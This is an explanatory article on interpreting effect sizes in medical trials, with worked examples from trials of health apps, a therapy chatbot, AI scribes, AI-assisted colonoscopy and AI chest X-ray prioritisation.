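The people who felt a little better had improved by nine points, so nine is the estimate of the smallest difference that matters. Some researchers would subtract the two points gained by people who noticed no change, and get seven. The estimate also depends on who takes part, since people in severe pain may need a bigger change before they call it an improvement. People are also poor at remembering how they felt two months ago, so they tend to judge the change by how they feel today. Published thresholds for the same questionnaire can therefore differ a lot.

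Distribution methods use only the spread of the scores. One common rule sets the threshold at half the standard deviation, so if pain scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, the threshold is nine. Another uses the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability). Reliability ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the questionnaire scores the same person. If it is 0.85, the threshold is about seven points. These thresholds help to show whether a change is larger than the noise in the scores, but they do not reflect what patients value, so a good anchor study is preferable where one exists.

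### An app for painful joints

A Dutch trial of Dr. Bart, an app for people with osteoarthritis of the knee or hip, shows how much a threshold can change the interpretation of a result. The app invites users to pick small, ready-made goals for a healthier life and reminds them to act on them. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it learns from data, but trials of AI health apps often measure the same kinds of outcome.

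In *Effect of the dr. Bart application on healthcare use and clinical outcomes* (2020), Pelle and colleagues compared the app with usual care in 427 people aged 50 or older (Pelle, Bevers and colleagues, *Economic Evaluation of the Dr. Bart Application*). The app made no clear difference to the primary outcome, which was how often people saw a hospital specialist. Pain, a secondary outcome, improved by 3.5 points more with the app than without it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

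The scale comes from two widely used questionnaires, KOOS for knees and HOOS for hips. The developers of KOOS have suggested 8 to 10 points as a minimal important difference, and some studies of people having knee replacements have found higher figures. A gain of 3.5 points is less than half the lowest of these figures. The result was statistically significant, so its confidence interval excludes zero. An interval for a difference in averages normally extends equally far in both directions, so the upper end of this one cannot be much above seven points, which is still short of eight.

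The questionnaire's pain section has nine questions in the knee version and ten in the hip version, each with five possible answers from no pain to extreme pain. Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 2.5 to 2.8 points. The app's average effect was slightly larger than the effect of changing one answer from "moderate" to "mild".

Even this may be generous, because people knew whether they had the app, and those who hoped it would help could easily have shifted one answer by one step. The PEDro database, which rates trials of physiotherapy, gives the trial by Pelle and colleagues 6 out of 10, with points lost for the lack of blinding and for incomplete follow-up. Healio's *Lifestyle app lowers costs, sets goals for patients with hip, knee OA* (2021) reports that the researchers described the effects as "small but positive", which seems fair.

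### What an average can hide

The threshold of 8 to 10 points applies to a change in one person, while the 3.5 points is a difference between the averages of two groups. An average gain of 3.5 points could mean that everyone improved by 3.5 points, which few would notice. It could also mean that 35% of people improved by 10 points and the rest did not improve, which would make the app well worth offering.

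Researchers often try to deal with this through a responder analysis, which compares the share of people in each group who improved by at least the minimal important difference. The difference between the two shares is an absolute risk difference, so it can be converted to a number needed to treat.

Suppose pain improves by an average of 2 points with usual care and 5.5 points with an app, and individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. If anyone who improves by at least 9 points counts as a responder, about 32% of people will respond with usual care and 41% with the app. That is one extra responder for every 11 people offered the app, which sounds much better than an average improvement that is 3.5 points larger.

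But these figures assume that the app helped everyone by exactly 3.5 points. The extra responders are people who would have improved by between 5.5 and 9 points without the app, and who reached the 9-point threshold with it. So a responder analysis can't show that some people benefit a great deal while others don't. It makes the average easier to picture but loses information, because a person who improved by 8.9 points counts the same as one who got worse. A trial therefore needs more patients to detect an effect measured this way.

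The example also shows why a count of responders means little without a control group, since almost a third of people responded without the app. *Office-Based Intraosseous Infiltrations of PRGF as an Effective Treatment for Knee Osteoarthritis* looked back at 85 knees that doctors had injected with a preparation made from the patient's own blood. Pain improved by more than the threshold in 75 of them, but there was no control group to show how many would have improved that much without the injections.

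Researchers could find out who benefits from the app by alternately giving it to the same people and withdrawing it several times, or by naming a promising subgroup in advance and testing the app on that group. Both methods are expensive, and few teams use either.

### A chatbot compared with a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a therapy chatbot based on a generative AI model. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (NEJM AI, 2025). They randomised 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, to use the chatbot for four weeks or join a waiting list.

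The reported effect sizes are large by Cohen's labels. The standardised mean difference was 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms, depending on whether the team measured it after four or eight weeks.

The result for depression looks more modest when measured in points. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 with the chatbot and by 2.6 on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5 points. By a common rule of thumb, five points is a worthwhile change for one patient. The changes had a standard deviation of about 6.1, which gives a d of 0.57 (3.5 ÷ 6.1), well below the published 0.85. The published figures presumably come from a statistical model that uses a different estimate of the difference or the spread. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but readers who compare d across trials should check that the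 researchers calculated it in the same way.

The waiting list probably makes the effect look bigger too. People given the chatbot get attention and a reason to expect to feel better soon, while people on a waiting list get neither, so part of the difference would have appeared with almost any friendly program. People waiting for treatment may also put off looking for other help. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa and colleagues, 2014) pooled trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people in control groups that got no treatment. The effect may also look bigger because participants rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in.

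The comparator can influence the effect size as much as the chatbot does. If Therabot had been compared with a simple self-help app whose users improved by a hypothetical 4.5 points, the difference between groups would have been 1.6 points and d would have been about 0.26. Therabot's users would still have improved by the same amount as in the actual trial.

The trial is still useful because many people with depression get no treatment, and for them waiting is close to the right comparison. But it can't show whether a clinic should replace its therapists, or even its leaflets, with the tool.

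### Choosing the difference a trial should detect

Before a trial starts, researchers must choose a target difference, the effect they want enough power to detect. The main guidance on this choice, DELTA² (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), recommends a difference that is realistic and that matters to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or clinicians.

To find out how large an effect must be to matter, researchers can use anchor studies, ask patients and clinicians directly, or calculate how large a benefit would justify the cost. Earlier trials and pilot studies help researchers judge how large an effect is realistic, but not whether anyone would consider it important.

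The two requirements can pull apart. The Kenyan team's target of halving treatment failures was certainly important but probably not realistic.

A team may also choose the difference to fit its sample size. If it can afford to enrol only 200 patients, it may calculate what difference a trial of that size could detect, then describe that difference as clinically important. Readers can check whether the protocol explains why the difference matters. If it gives only a standardised difference and a reference to "prior literature", it is hard to tell who would care about an effect of that size.

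### AI tools that write doctors' notes

The minimal important difference is about patients, but many AI tools are meant to help clinicians. The best-studied of these tools are AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct. Their makers promise that the scribes will save time and reduce burnout.

Two randomised trials have tested this. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 doctors got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of Abridge's scribe at the University of Wisconsin. All 66 clinicians eventually got the scribe, but they were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, a design known as a stepped-wedge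 trial.

| Scribe | Time spent on notes | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla (UCLA) | 9.5% less (1.8% to 17.2% less) | 0.23 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4 (0.46 lower to 0.01 higher) |
| DAX Copilot (UCLA) | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | 0.32 points lower on the same scale (0.08 to 0.55 lower) |
| Abridge (Wisconsin) | 20 minutes less per eight-hour day (15 to 26 minutes less) | 0.44 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5 |

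The Wisconsin figure for time saved excludes a few extreme values. The burnout figure comes from *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research on such tools.

Nabla's 9.5% reduction in time per note was statistically significant but saved very little time. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that doctors with Nabla cut 41 seconds from each note, while doctors with no scribe cut 18 seconds over the same period, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds. A doctor with 20 visits a day would save less than eight minutes. The doctors in the trial averaged about 300 visits each in two months, or roughly seven per working day, so they saved under three minutes a day. The savings were small partly because the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits.

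The 20 minutes saved in Wisconsin could matter more, because it is about the length of an appointment. Its value depends heavily on when clinicians save the time. They often complain most about finishing their notes at night, and the evidence that this work decreased is weaker. After Afshar and Baumann removed the extreme values, the estimated reduction in work outside normal hours was about 11 minutes a day, with an interval from 0 to 23 minutes.

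### How much less burnout is enough?

Burnout scores are harder to interpret than minutes. If a score averages several answers on a five-step scale, a 0.44-point drop is equivalent to lowering nearly half of the answers by one step. That seems enough for a clinician to notice. The UCLA reductions of 0.23 and 0.32 points correspond to lowering a quarter to a third of the answers by one step.

The Wisconsin team set a target in advance, a standardised difference of 0.44, which it described as clinically meaningful on the basis of earlier research. Burnout scores at the start had a standard deviation of about 0.7 within each wave, so the target was equivalent to roughly 0.3 points. Burnout fell by 0.44 points, which exceeded the target (the match between the two 0.44 figures is a coincidence). The trial's second primary outcome, professional fulfilment, measures how rewarding people find their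 work. It needed to rise by about 0.33 points to meet the same target, but it rose by 0.14, and the change was not significant.

Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. These percentages match 37 of 66 people and 23 of 65, which suggests that they compare everyone at the start of the trial with almost everyone at the end. If so, the comparison is not randomised, and other changes at the clinics during those months could have contributed to the drop. The figures then would not establish that the scribe led to one fewer exhausted clinician for every five who got it.

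*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The same doubt applies to this result because the study had no control group. Without a control group, the UCLA trial would have overstated Nabla's effect as a saving of 41 seconds, even though doctors without it also saved 18 seconds.

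Exhaustion fell at least as much with DAX Copilot as with Nabla, even though DAX Copilot saved almost no time. DAX Copilot users also rated their workload about 40 points lower on a 400-point scale. One explanation is that the scribes make the work less tiring without making it much shorter, because doctors no longer have to remember everything while listening. Another is that doctors who had volunteered for a promising new tool gave hopeful answers. Doctors in both trials could tell whether they had a scribe, so we can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

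Doctors tend to overestimate the time they save. Researchers at Stanford piloted a different tool, which drafts the summary a patient takes home from hospital. These summaries take 15 to 30 minutes to write, according to Stanford (2026). The trade publication TechTarget reports that nearly a third of the clinicians thought the tool saved them more than 15 minutes each time, while computer records showed an average saving of 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers called clinically meaningful. But only ten doctors answered the survey, and two of them had become more burnt out.

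*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled results on documentation time across studies and found a standardised mean difference of −0.24, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61, which is compatible with either a large saving or a moderate increase in time. AI scribes probably do make many doctors' days more bearable, but the case for them rests more on how doctors feel than on time saved.

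### Do small savings add up?

Supporters of these tools reasonably reply that a few minutes may be trivial for one doctor but could add up across a health system with thousands of doctors and millions of visits. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* makes this argument about emergency departments, where saving a little time on each patient could improve wellbeing and shorten queues.

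For some outcomes, small average effects clearly matter across a large population. EAGLE's 0.5 percentage point increase means that one extra person in 200 gets a diagnosis, while nothing changes for the other 199. Among a million patients, that is 5,000 more diagnoses. Small changes in a risk factor can matter in a similar way. Ong and colleagues found that AI-based phone programmes lowered systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) by about 3 mm Hg. No patient could feel that change, but large trials of blood pressure drugs have found that a 5 mm Hg reduction prevents about a tenth of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, so a lasting 3 mm Hg reduction across a whole population would be valuable.

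Minutes are different because they are hard to pool. The largest study of AI scribes followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than non-adopters, after adjusting for earlier differences. The study was not randomised, but if the scribes caused the whole difference and every adopter worked eight scheduled hours, the adopters would together save about 480 hours a day. That equals the scheduled hours of 60 clinicians, but each adopter would have only 16 minutes of it.

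The saving added far less capacity than 60 extra clinicians would. Sixteen minutes a day comes to 80 minutes over a full week, enough for four 20-minute appointments, but according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, the clinicians fitted in about half an extra visit a week. Some of the remaining time went into other work on the same computer, since total time in the records system fell by only 13.4 minutes. Across all the adopters, half a visit each still comes to some 900 extra visits a week, about an eighth of the number that would fit in the time saved.

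A study in Singapore suggests that clinicians spend some of the time a scribe saves looking at the patient. Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time 169 consultations by nine clinicians. With a scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3, and clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation instead of 70%. Total time per patient fell by half a minute, which was not statistically significant in so small a study. Patients may well prefer the eye contact to a shorter queue, but the time saving would disappoint a manager who had budgeted for more appointments.

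Time savings also varied widely between users. Primary care clinicians in the five-institution study saved about 27 minutes, according to TechTarget, and people who used the scribe more saved more time. A health system might therefore do better to give scribes to the doctors who spend the longest on notes than to everyone. It would need to test this, because frequent users may differ from other users in ways unrelated to the scribe.

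Hospitals save money most easily when they can cut whole units of something they buy. After its trial, Wisconsin expanded the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, and the number using its older virtual scribe service fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann estimate that this reduced costs by $4.4 million. The savings came from buying less of the older service, so they did not depend on the AI scribe saving doctors any time.

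Small harms add up in the same way. Doctors in the UCLA trial said they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts. Wisconsin's clinicians have already created more than 208,000 notes with their scribe. If one note in 1,000 contained an uncorrected error that affected care, that would be about 200 patients.

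## Outcomes that stand in for patient benefit

Finding more polyps or reporting scans sooner matters mainly because people expect it to lead to something else, such as fewer deaths from cancer. Patients don't feel either change, so they can't say how large it should be, whereas they can say how much less pain they would notice.

A surrogate outcome is a marker that researchers use in place of the patient-important outcome they hope it predicts. For example, they may count polyps found instead of bowel cancers prevented. A process outcome measures what clinicians or services do, such as how quickly they report scans. It also stands in for patient benefit when someone presents it as evidence of better health.

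### Why researchers use stand-ins

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any polyps they find, which are small growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can slowly turn into cancer. Doctors miss some adenomas, so several companies sell software that analyzes the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The software is meant to prevent cancer by helping doctors find more adenomas.

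Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people develop bowel cancer within three years of a colonoscopy, and the software prevents a quarter of those cancers. A trial with 80% power would need about 110,000 people in each group to detect that reduction. It would need only about 590 in each to detect a rise from 37% to 45% in the share of people found to have at least one adenoma.

The larger trial would also need three years of follow-up, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software by then. Researchers have therefore run dozens of trials that count polyps instead.

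### When a marker can replace the outcome

A good surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. The drugs increased the risk of death. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

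The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in 1989 for markers that stand in for patient outcomes. Roughly, the marker should capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once you know a patient's marker, knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. Few markers meet this standard, because most treatments affect patients in more than one way.

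A more practical test is to compare many trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. If the marker is a good stand-in, trials showing larger effects on the marker will also show larger effects on the outcome. The table shows four invented trials of polyp-finding software, with two possible sets of results for cancer.

| Trial | Rise in share of people with an adenoma found | Later cancers if the marker is a good stand-in | Later cancers if it is a poor one |
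|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 5% fewer | 12% fewer |
| B | 5 points | 14% fewer | 1% more |
| C | 8 points | 21% fewer | 4% fewer |
| D | 12 points | 30% fewer | 2% fewer |

If the third column were true and a fifth trial found a rise of 10 points, researchers could reasonably predict about 25% fewer cancers without waiting for them. The same rise would not help them predict the change in cancers if the fourth column were true. With enough trials, statisticians can calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker that would let them predict some benefit with confidence.

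Blood pressure is a good stand-in for stroke risk, since drugs that lower it further generally prevent more strokes. But even a well-tested marker can fail with a new kind of treatment. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib, which works differently, lowered LDL cholesterol by about a quarter in a trial of 15,000 people, but more people died in the group taking it than in the group that wasn't.

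Process outcomes need similar evidence, and sometimes it already exists. Large randomised trials have shown that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack. If software leads doctors to give aspirin to more of the patients who should have it, one can be fairly confident that the software helps those patients, even if its trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

### Do doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancer?

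Colonoscopy trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The evidence for using it as a stand-in for patient benefit comes mainly from comparing doctors. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) notes that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each extra percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between examinations. If the same relationship held when software raised the rate, an 8-point rise would prevent about 22% of these cancers (1 − 0.97⁸).

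There are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, nobody assigned patients or detection rates to these doctors at random. A doctor who finds many adenomas probably also examines the bowel more slowly, cleans it better and removes polyps more completely. Software that draws boxes around possible polyps helps a doctor spot them but does not necessarily improve the rest of the procedure.

Second, the benefit of a higher detection rate may level off. Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, cite a review that found that raising the rate above about 37% does not seem to reduce cancer further when colonoscopy is the first screening test. They add that no one has established whether this also holds for people who have a colonoscopy because of a positive stool test.

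The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* reports that no randomised trial of the software has measured how many people get bowel cancer or die of it, so estimates of the cancers it prevents come from computer models. Nobody can therefore fill in the invented table with real figures yet. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, say that large studies such as ACCEPT, which is still under way, will be essential for finding out whether the software affects these outcomes.

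### What 44 trials found

In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (2024), Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 participants and looked separately at advanced lesions, the growths most likely to become cancer. An adenoma usually counts as advanced if it is at least 10 mm across or looks more dangerous under the microscope.

| | With software | Without software |
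|---|---|---|
| People with at least one adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| People with at least one advanced lesion | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Advanced lesions per colonoscopy | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The published counts for the first figure (7,098 of 16,253) come to 43.7%, but with either percentage, the software clearly helped doctors find adenomas. They found at least one adenoma in one additional person for roughly every 12 examinations, and an advanced lesion in one additional person for about every 80.

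The increase in the share of people with an advanced lesion was statistically significant (relative risk 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.32), but the increase in the number of advanced lesions per colonoscopy was not. These results are compatible because the interval for the number per colonoscopy runs from 0.01 fewer to 0.02 more, which includes both no increase and one extra lesion in every 80 colonoscopies.

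Doctors working without the software found roughly one advanced lesion for every five adenomas. The extra finds with the software included about one for every 20. This comparison is rough because not all the trials counted advanced lesions, and some of those lesions are not adenomas. Still, it suggests that a rise in the detection rate is worth less when it comes from software than from a better doctor.

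Doctors using the software also removed almost two extra harmless polyps for every ten colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate doesn't include these polyps, so it doesn't show the increase in unnecessary removals.

Even a gain in adenoma detection is not guaranteed. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, in which experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of people with the software and 37.7% without it. The trial analysed only 497 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a far larger study, which randomised hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration and covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. It reports that detection rose by 4 percentage points at the hospitals that received the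 software and fell slightly at the others.

### Trials in people with positive stool tests

Many countries first test people's stools for hidden blood and offer a colonoscopy only to those who test positive. These people are much more likely to have an advanced lesion, so one might expect software to help them most.

*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy in 3,213 people in Spain. Spada and colleagues ran a similar trial at three Italian hospitals. Both teams sensibly chose advanced lesions as the primary outcome. The Taiwanese trial by Hsu and colleagues instead used the adenoma detection rate, and about a third of its participants had a colonoscopy for other reasons.

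| Trial | People analysed | At least one adenoma, with and without software | Advanced lesions, with and without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 3,213 | 64.2% and 62.0% | 34.8% and 34.6% of people |
| Italy | 1,009 | 67.6% and 59.8% | 21.3% and 20.5% of people |
| Taiwan | 1,356 | 58.5% and 53.3% | 0.26 and 0.24 per colonoscopy |

None of the three trials found a significant increase in detection of advanced lesions. The Spanish figures are higher than the Italian ones partly because the Spanish team also counted advanced serrated polyps, another kind of growth that can become cancer.

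In the Spanish trial, the confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.92 to 1.10, so a 16% increase like the one in the pooled trials is unlikely for these patients. A smaller increase is still possible, since a relative risk of 1.10 would mean finding advanced lesions in about 3.5 more people per 100. The Italian trial was smaller, and its interval for the difference in detection ranged from a decrease of 4.3 percentage points to an increase of 6.1. The software may therefore find a few more advanced lesions in people with positive stool tests, but neither trial is evidence that it does.

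Medtronic, the software's manufacturer, paid for the Spanish trial and lent the devices for the Italian one. This is less worrying than usual because the main results were disappointing for the company.

### Why small polyps account for most of the gain

In the Italian trial, doctors using the software found 922 adenomas, compared with 675 for doctors without it, in groups of almost the same size.

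| Size of adenoma | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 675 | 437 |
| 6 to 9 mm | 140 | 132 |
| 10 mm or more | 104 | 106 |

Of the 247 extra adenomas, 238 were no more than 5 mm across. In Taiwan, adenomas of this size accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pooled 13 trials and also found a modest gain for polyps of up to 5 mm and almost none for larger ones, though the certainty of that evidence was low or very low. One of the two institutions behind the review is an AI company, but leaving out its system made little difference to the results.

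Software can increase detection most for the kinds of polyp that doctors miss most often. Spada and colleagues cite studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row, to see what the first one had missed. Doctors missed 26% of all adenomas but only 9% of advanced ones. If software found half of the adenomas that doctors miss in each group, doctors would find about 18% more adenomas overall but only 5% more advanced ones. Software can also mark only what the camera sees, so it can't detect a large polyp hidden behind a fold of the bowel.

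A 5% relative gain in the Spanish trial would have raised the share of people with an advanced lesion from 34.6% to about 36.3%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 12,000 people in each group, and the trial had about 1,600.

The way researchers calculate the detection rate gives small polyps even more weight. A person with one 3 mm adenoma counts the same as a person with one 20 mm adenoma. Doctors usually find large adenomas without help, so nearly all the people the software adds to the total have only small ones.

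Most small adenomas will never become cancer, and removing those is overdiagnosis, but a few would become cancer if left in place. Hsu and colleagues point out that the adenomas doctors miss tend to be small or flat and deep inside the bowel, and that missed growths are a major cause of cancer after colonoscopy. The Spanish trial did find more flat growths and more adenomas in that part of the bowel. This is the best argument for treating the detection rate as a useful marker, as *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026) does when it calls the evidence for the software "generally very strong". There is strong evidence that the software finds more adenomas, but much weaker evidence that the extra adenomas matter to patients' health.

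The software may also do more for less experienced doctors. All the doctors in the Italian trial had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In Taiwan, doctors with less experience than that found adenomas in 58.0% of people with the software and 47.9% without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) also reports that such doctors detected adenomas better with the software. Doctors who miss more small adenomas probably also miss more large ones, so a large trial among less experienced doctors, with advanced lesions as the primary outcome, would be worthwhile.

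Soleymanjahi and colleagues, quoted in the American College of Physicians' *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), suggest a more ambitious trial that would count cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy and randomise doctors instead of patients. Randomising doctors would keep habits they pick up from the software out of the control group.

### The 2026 study of interval cancers

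In May 2026, researchers presented a study that seemed to supply the missing evidence on cancer. It used TriNetX, a network of American health records, to compare colonoscopies from 2015 to 2019 with those from 2022 to 2025. The researchers matched patients on characteristics such as age, which left more than 1.5 million people in each group.

HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports the main results. The team counted interval cancers, which appear between one examination and the next, if they were diagnosed 6 to 36 months after the colonoscopy.

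| | 2015–2019 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma found | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Advanced adenoma found | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Interval cancer | 0.21% | 0.11% |

A drop from 0.21% to 0.11% would mean one fewer cancer per 1,000 people, which would be a very large benefit for software of this kind. HMP Global comments that the findings suggest a meaningful clinical benefit from better detection, but there are several reasons not to believe this yet.

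The study compared two time periods, not people who had the software with people who didn't. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), the earlier period represented practice before AI was widely used, and the later one represented the years in which hospitals adopted it. Many colonoscopies in the later period must have taken place without the software. If half of that period's colonoscopies did, the software would have had to prevent about 94% of interval cancers in the other half to produce a 47% drop overall.

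The recorded detection rates are also implausibly low. In the trials, doctors working without the software found adenomas in 37% of people, about 20 times the rate in the earlier records. Those records must have left out most of the adenomas doctors found, since doctors surely did not miss 95% of them. Better record-keeping could then explain why the recorded rate doubled. If doctors found adenomas in 37% of people in both periods, but the share recorded in the database rose from one in 20 to one in 10, the recorded rate would rise from about 1.8% to 3.7%.

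Differences in follow-up could explain much of the drop in cancers. Researchers could look for cancers over the full three years after every colonoscopy done between 2015 and 2019, but not after those done in 2025. If the later colonoscopies were spread evenly over the four years and the records ended in December 2025, the average person would have been under observation for only about 17 of the 30 months between 6 and 36 months after the colonoscopy. If cancers appeared at a steady pace and the true rate had not changed, the recorded rate would still fall from 0.21% to about 0.12%.

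That is almost all of the reported difference. The researchers may have corrected for unequal follow-up, and if so this explanation fails, but no correction appears in the published summaries. People who changed hospitals could cause a similar problem, because the records would not include cancers diagnosed outside the network.

The timing is also odd, because small adenomas usually take many years to become cancer, so removing more of them in 2023 should prevent few cancers by 2025. Cancers that appear within three years are more likely to come from large growths or early cancers that the doctor missed, and the trials suggest that the software helps doctors find few more of those. The software may have prevented some interval cancers, but this study gives little idea of how many. A more convincing study would record which examinations used the software and follow everyone for the same length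 of time.

### LungIMPACT

Process outcomes can also mislead when the tool speeds up a step that was never the main cause of delay. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest recent example, the LungIMPACT trial at five English hospital trusts.

The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested. A program called qXR read all of them, and radiologists could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, the program also alerted the reporting staff to X-rays that looked abnormal so that they could report those first. The trial therefore tested the effect of reordering the queue, not of having AI at all.

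Reports did come faster on those days, with the median time from X-ray to report falling from 47.0 hours to 34.1 (p < 0.001). If time to report had been the primary outcome, reviewers who count significant results would have listed LungIMPACT as a success. But the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), shows that the team had chosen two later outcomes in advance: the time to a CT scan, which gives a much more detailed picture than an X-ray, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis.

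| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The wait for a CT scan is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because it includes many scans that patients had months later for unrelated reasons. Among scans done within 14 days of the X-ray, the median wait was eight days in both groups. How far cancers had spread by diagnosis also did not differ significantly between the groups.

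### Thirteen hours out of 46 days

Most of this was predictable from simple arithmetic. Without prioritisation, the median wait for a diagnosis was 46 days, or 1,104 hours. The 13 hours saved on reporting are about 1% of that. If every later step had started 13 hours sooner, the wait would have fallen to about 45 and a half days.

The 13-hour figure is the difference between medians for all X-rays, and the saving may have been greater for the suspicious ones that moved up the queue. But even making every report instant would typically save only 47 hours, about 4% of the wait.

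The arithmetic is useful because the trial could not have detected such a small effect. Only 558 people were diagnosed with lung cancer, and the team had planned to detect a reduction of 10 days. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly a week either way. Woznitza and colleagues write that they "conclusively" showed that prioritisation made no difference to either primary outcome. The claim is reasonable for time to CT, where the interval runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer, but too strong for time to diagnosis. The two-day difference in median time to diagnosis may well be chance, since it is several times larger than the effect we would expect from faster reporting.

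Most of the delay came later. The hospital's announcement (UCLH, 2026) quotes Woznitza as saying that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next", including telling the patient and finding appointments for the scan and the clinic. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 241 scans in the prioritisation group and 236 in the other group met that limit. When the radiologist and the program both classified a cancer patient's X-ray as abnormal, the median time was 8 days to the scan and 38 days to the diagnosis, which left about a month of waiting after the scan.

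An earlier trial with some of the same researchers had given them reason for hope. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), specially trained radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Reporting an X-ray two days sooner can't by itself save 31 days, so if the result is right, most of the gain must have come from what happened after the report. The trial included only 49 people with lung cancer, so the true saving could be much smaller.

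The program may be more useful for finding cancers than for reordering the queue. In 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer, it had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist's report had not. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days. Some might have been diagnosed weeks earlier if the radiologist had acted on the program's finding, though LungIMPACT did not test this. The program also raised many false alarms, so acting on all its findings would mean scanning many healthy people.

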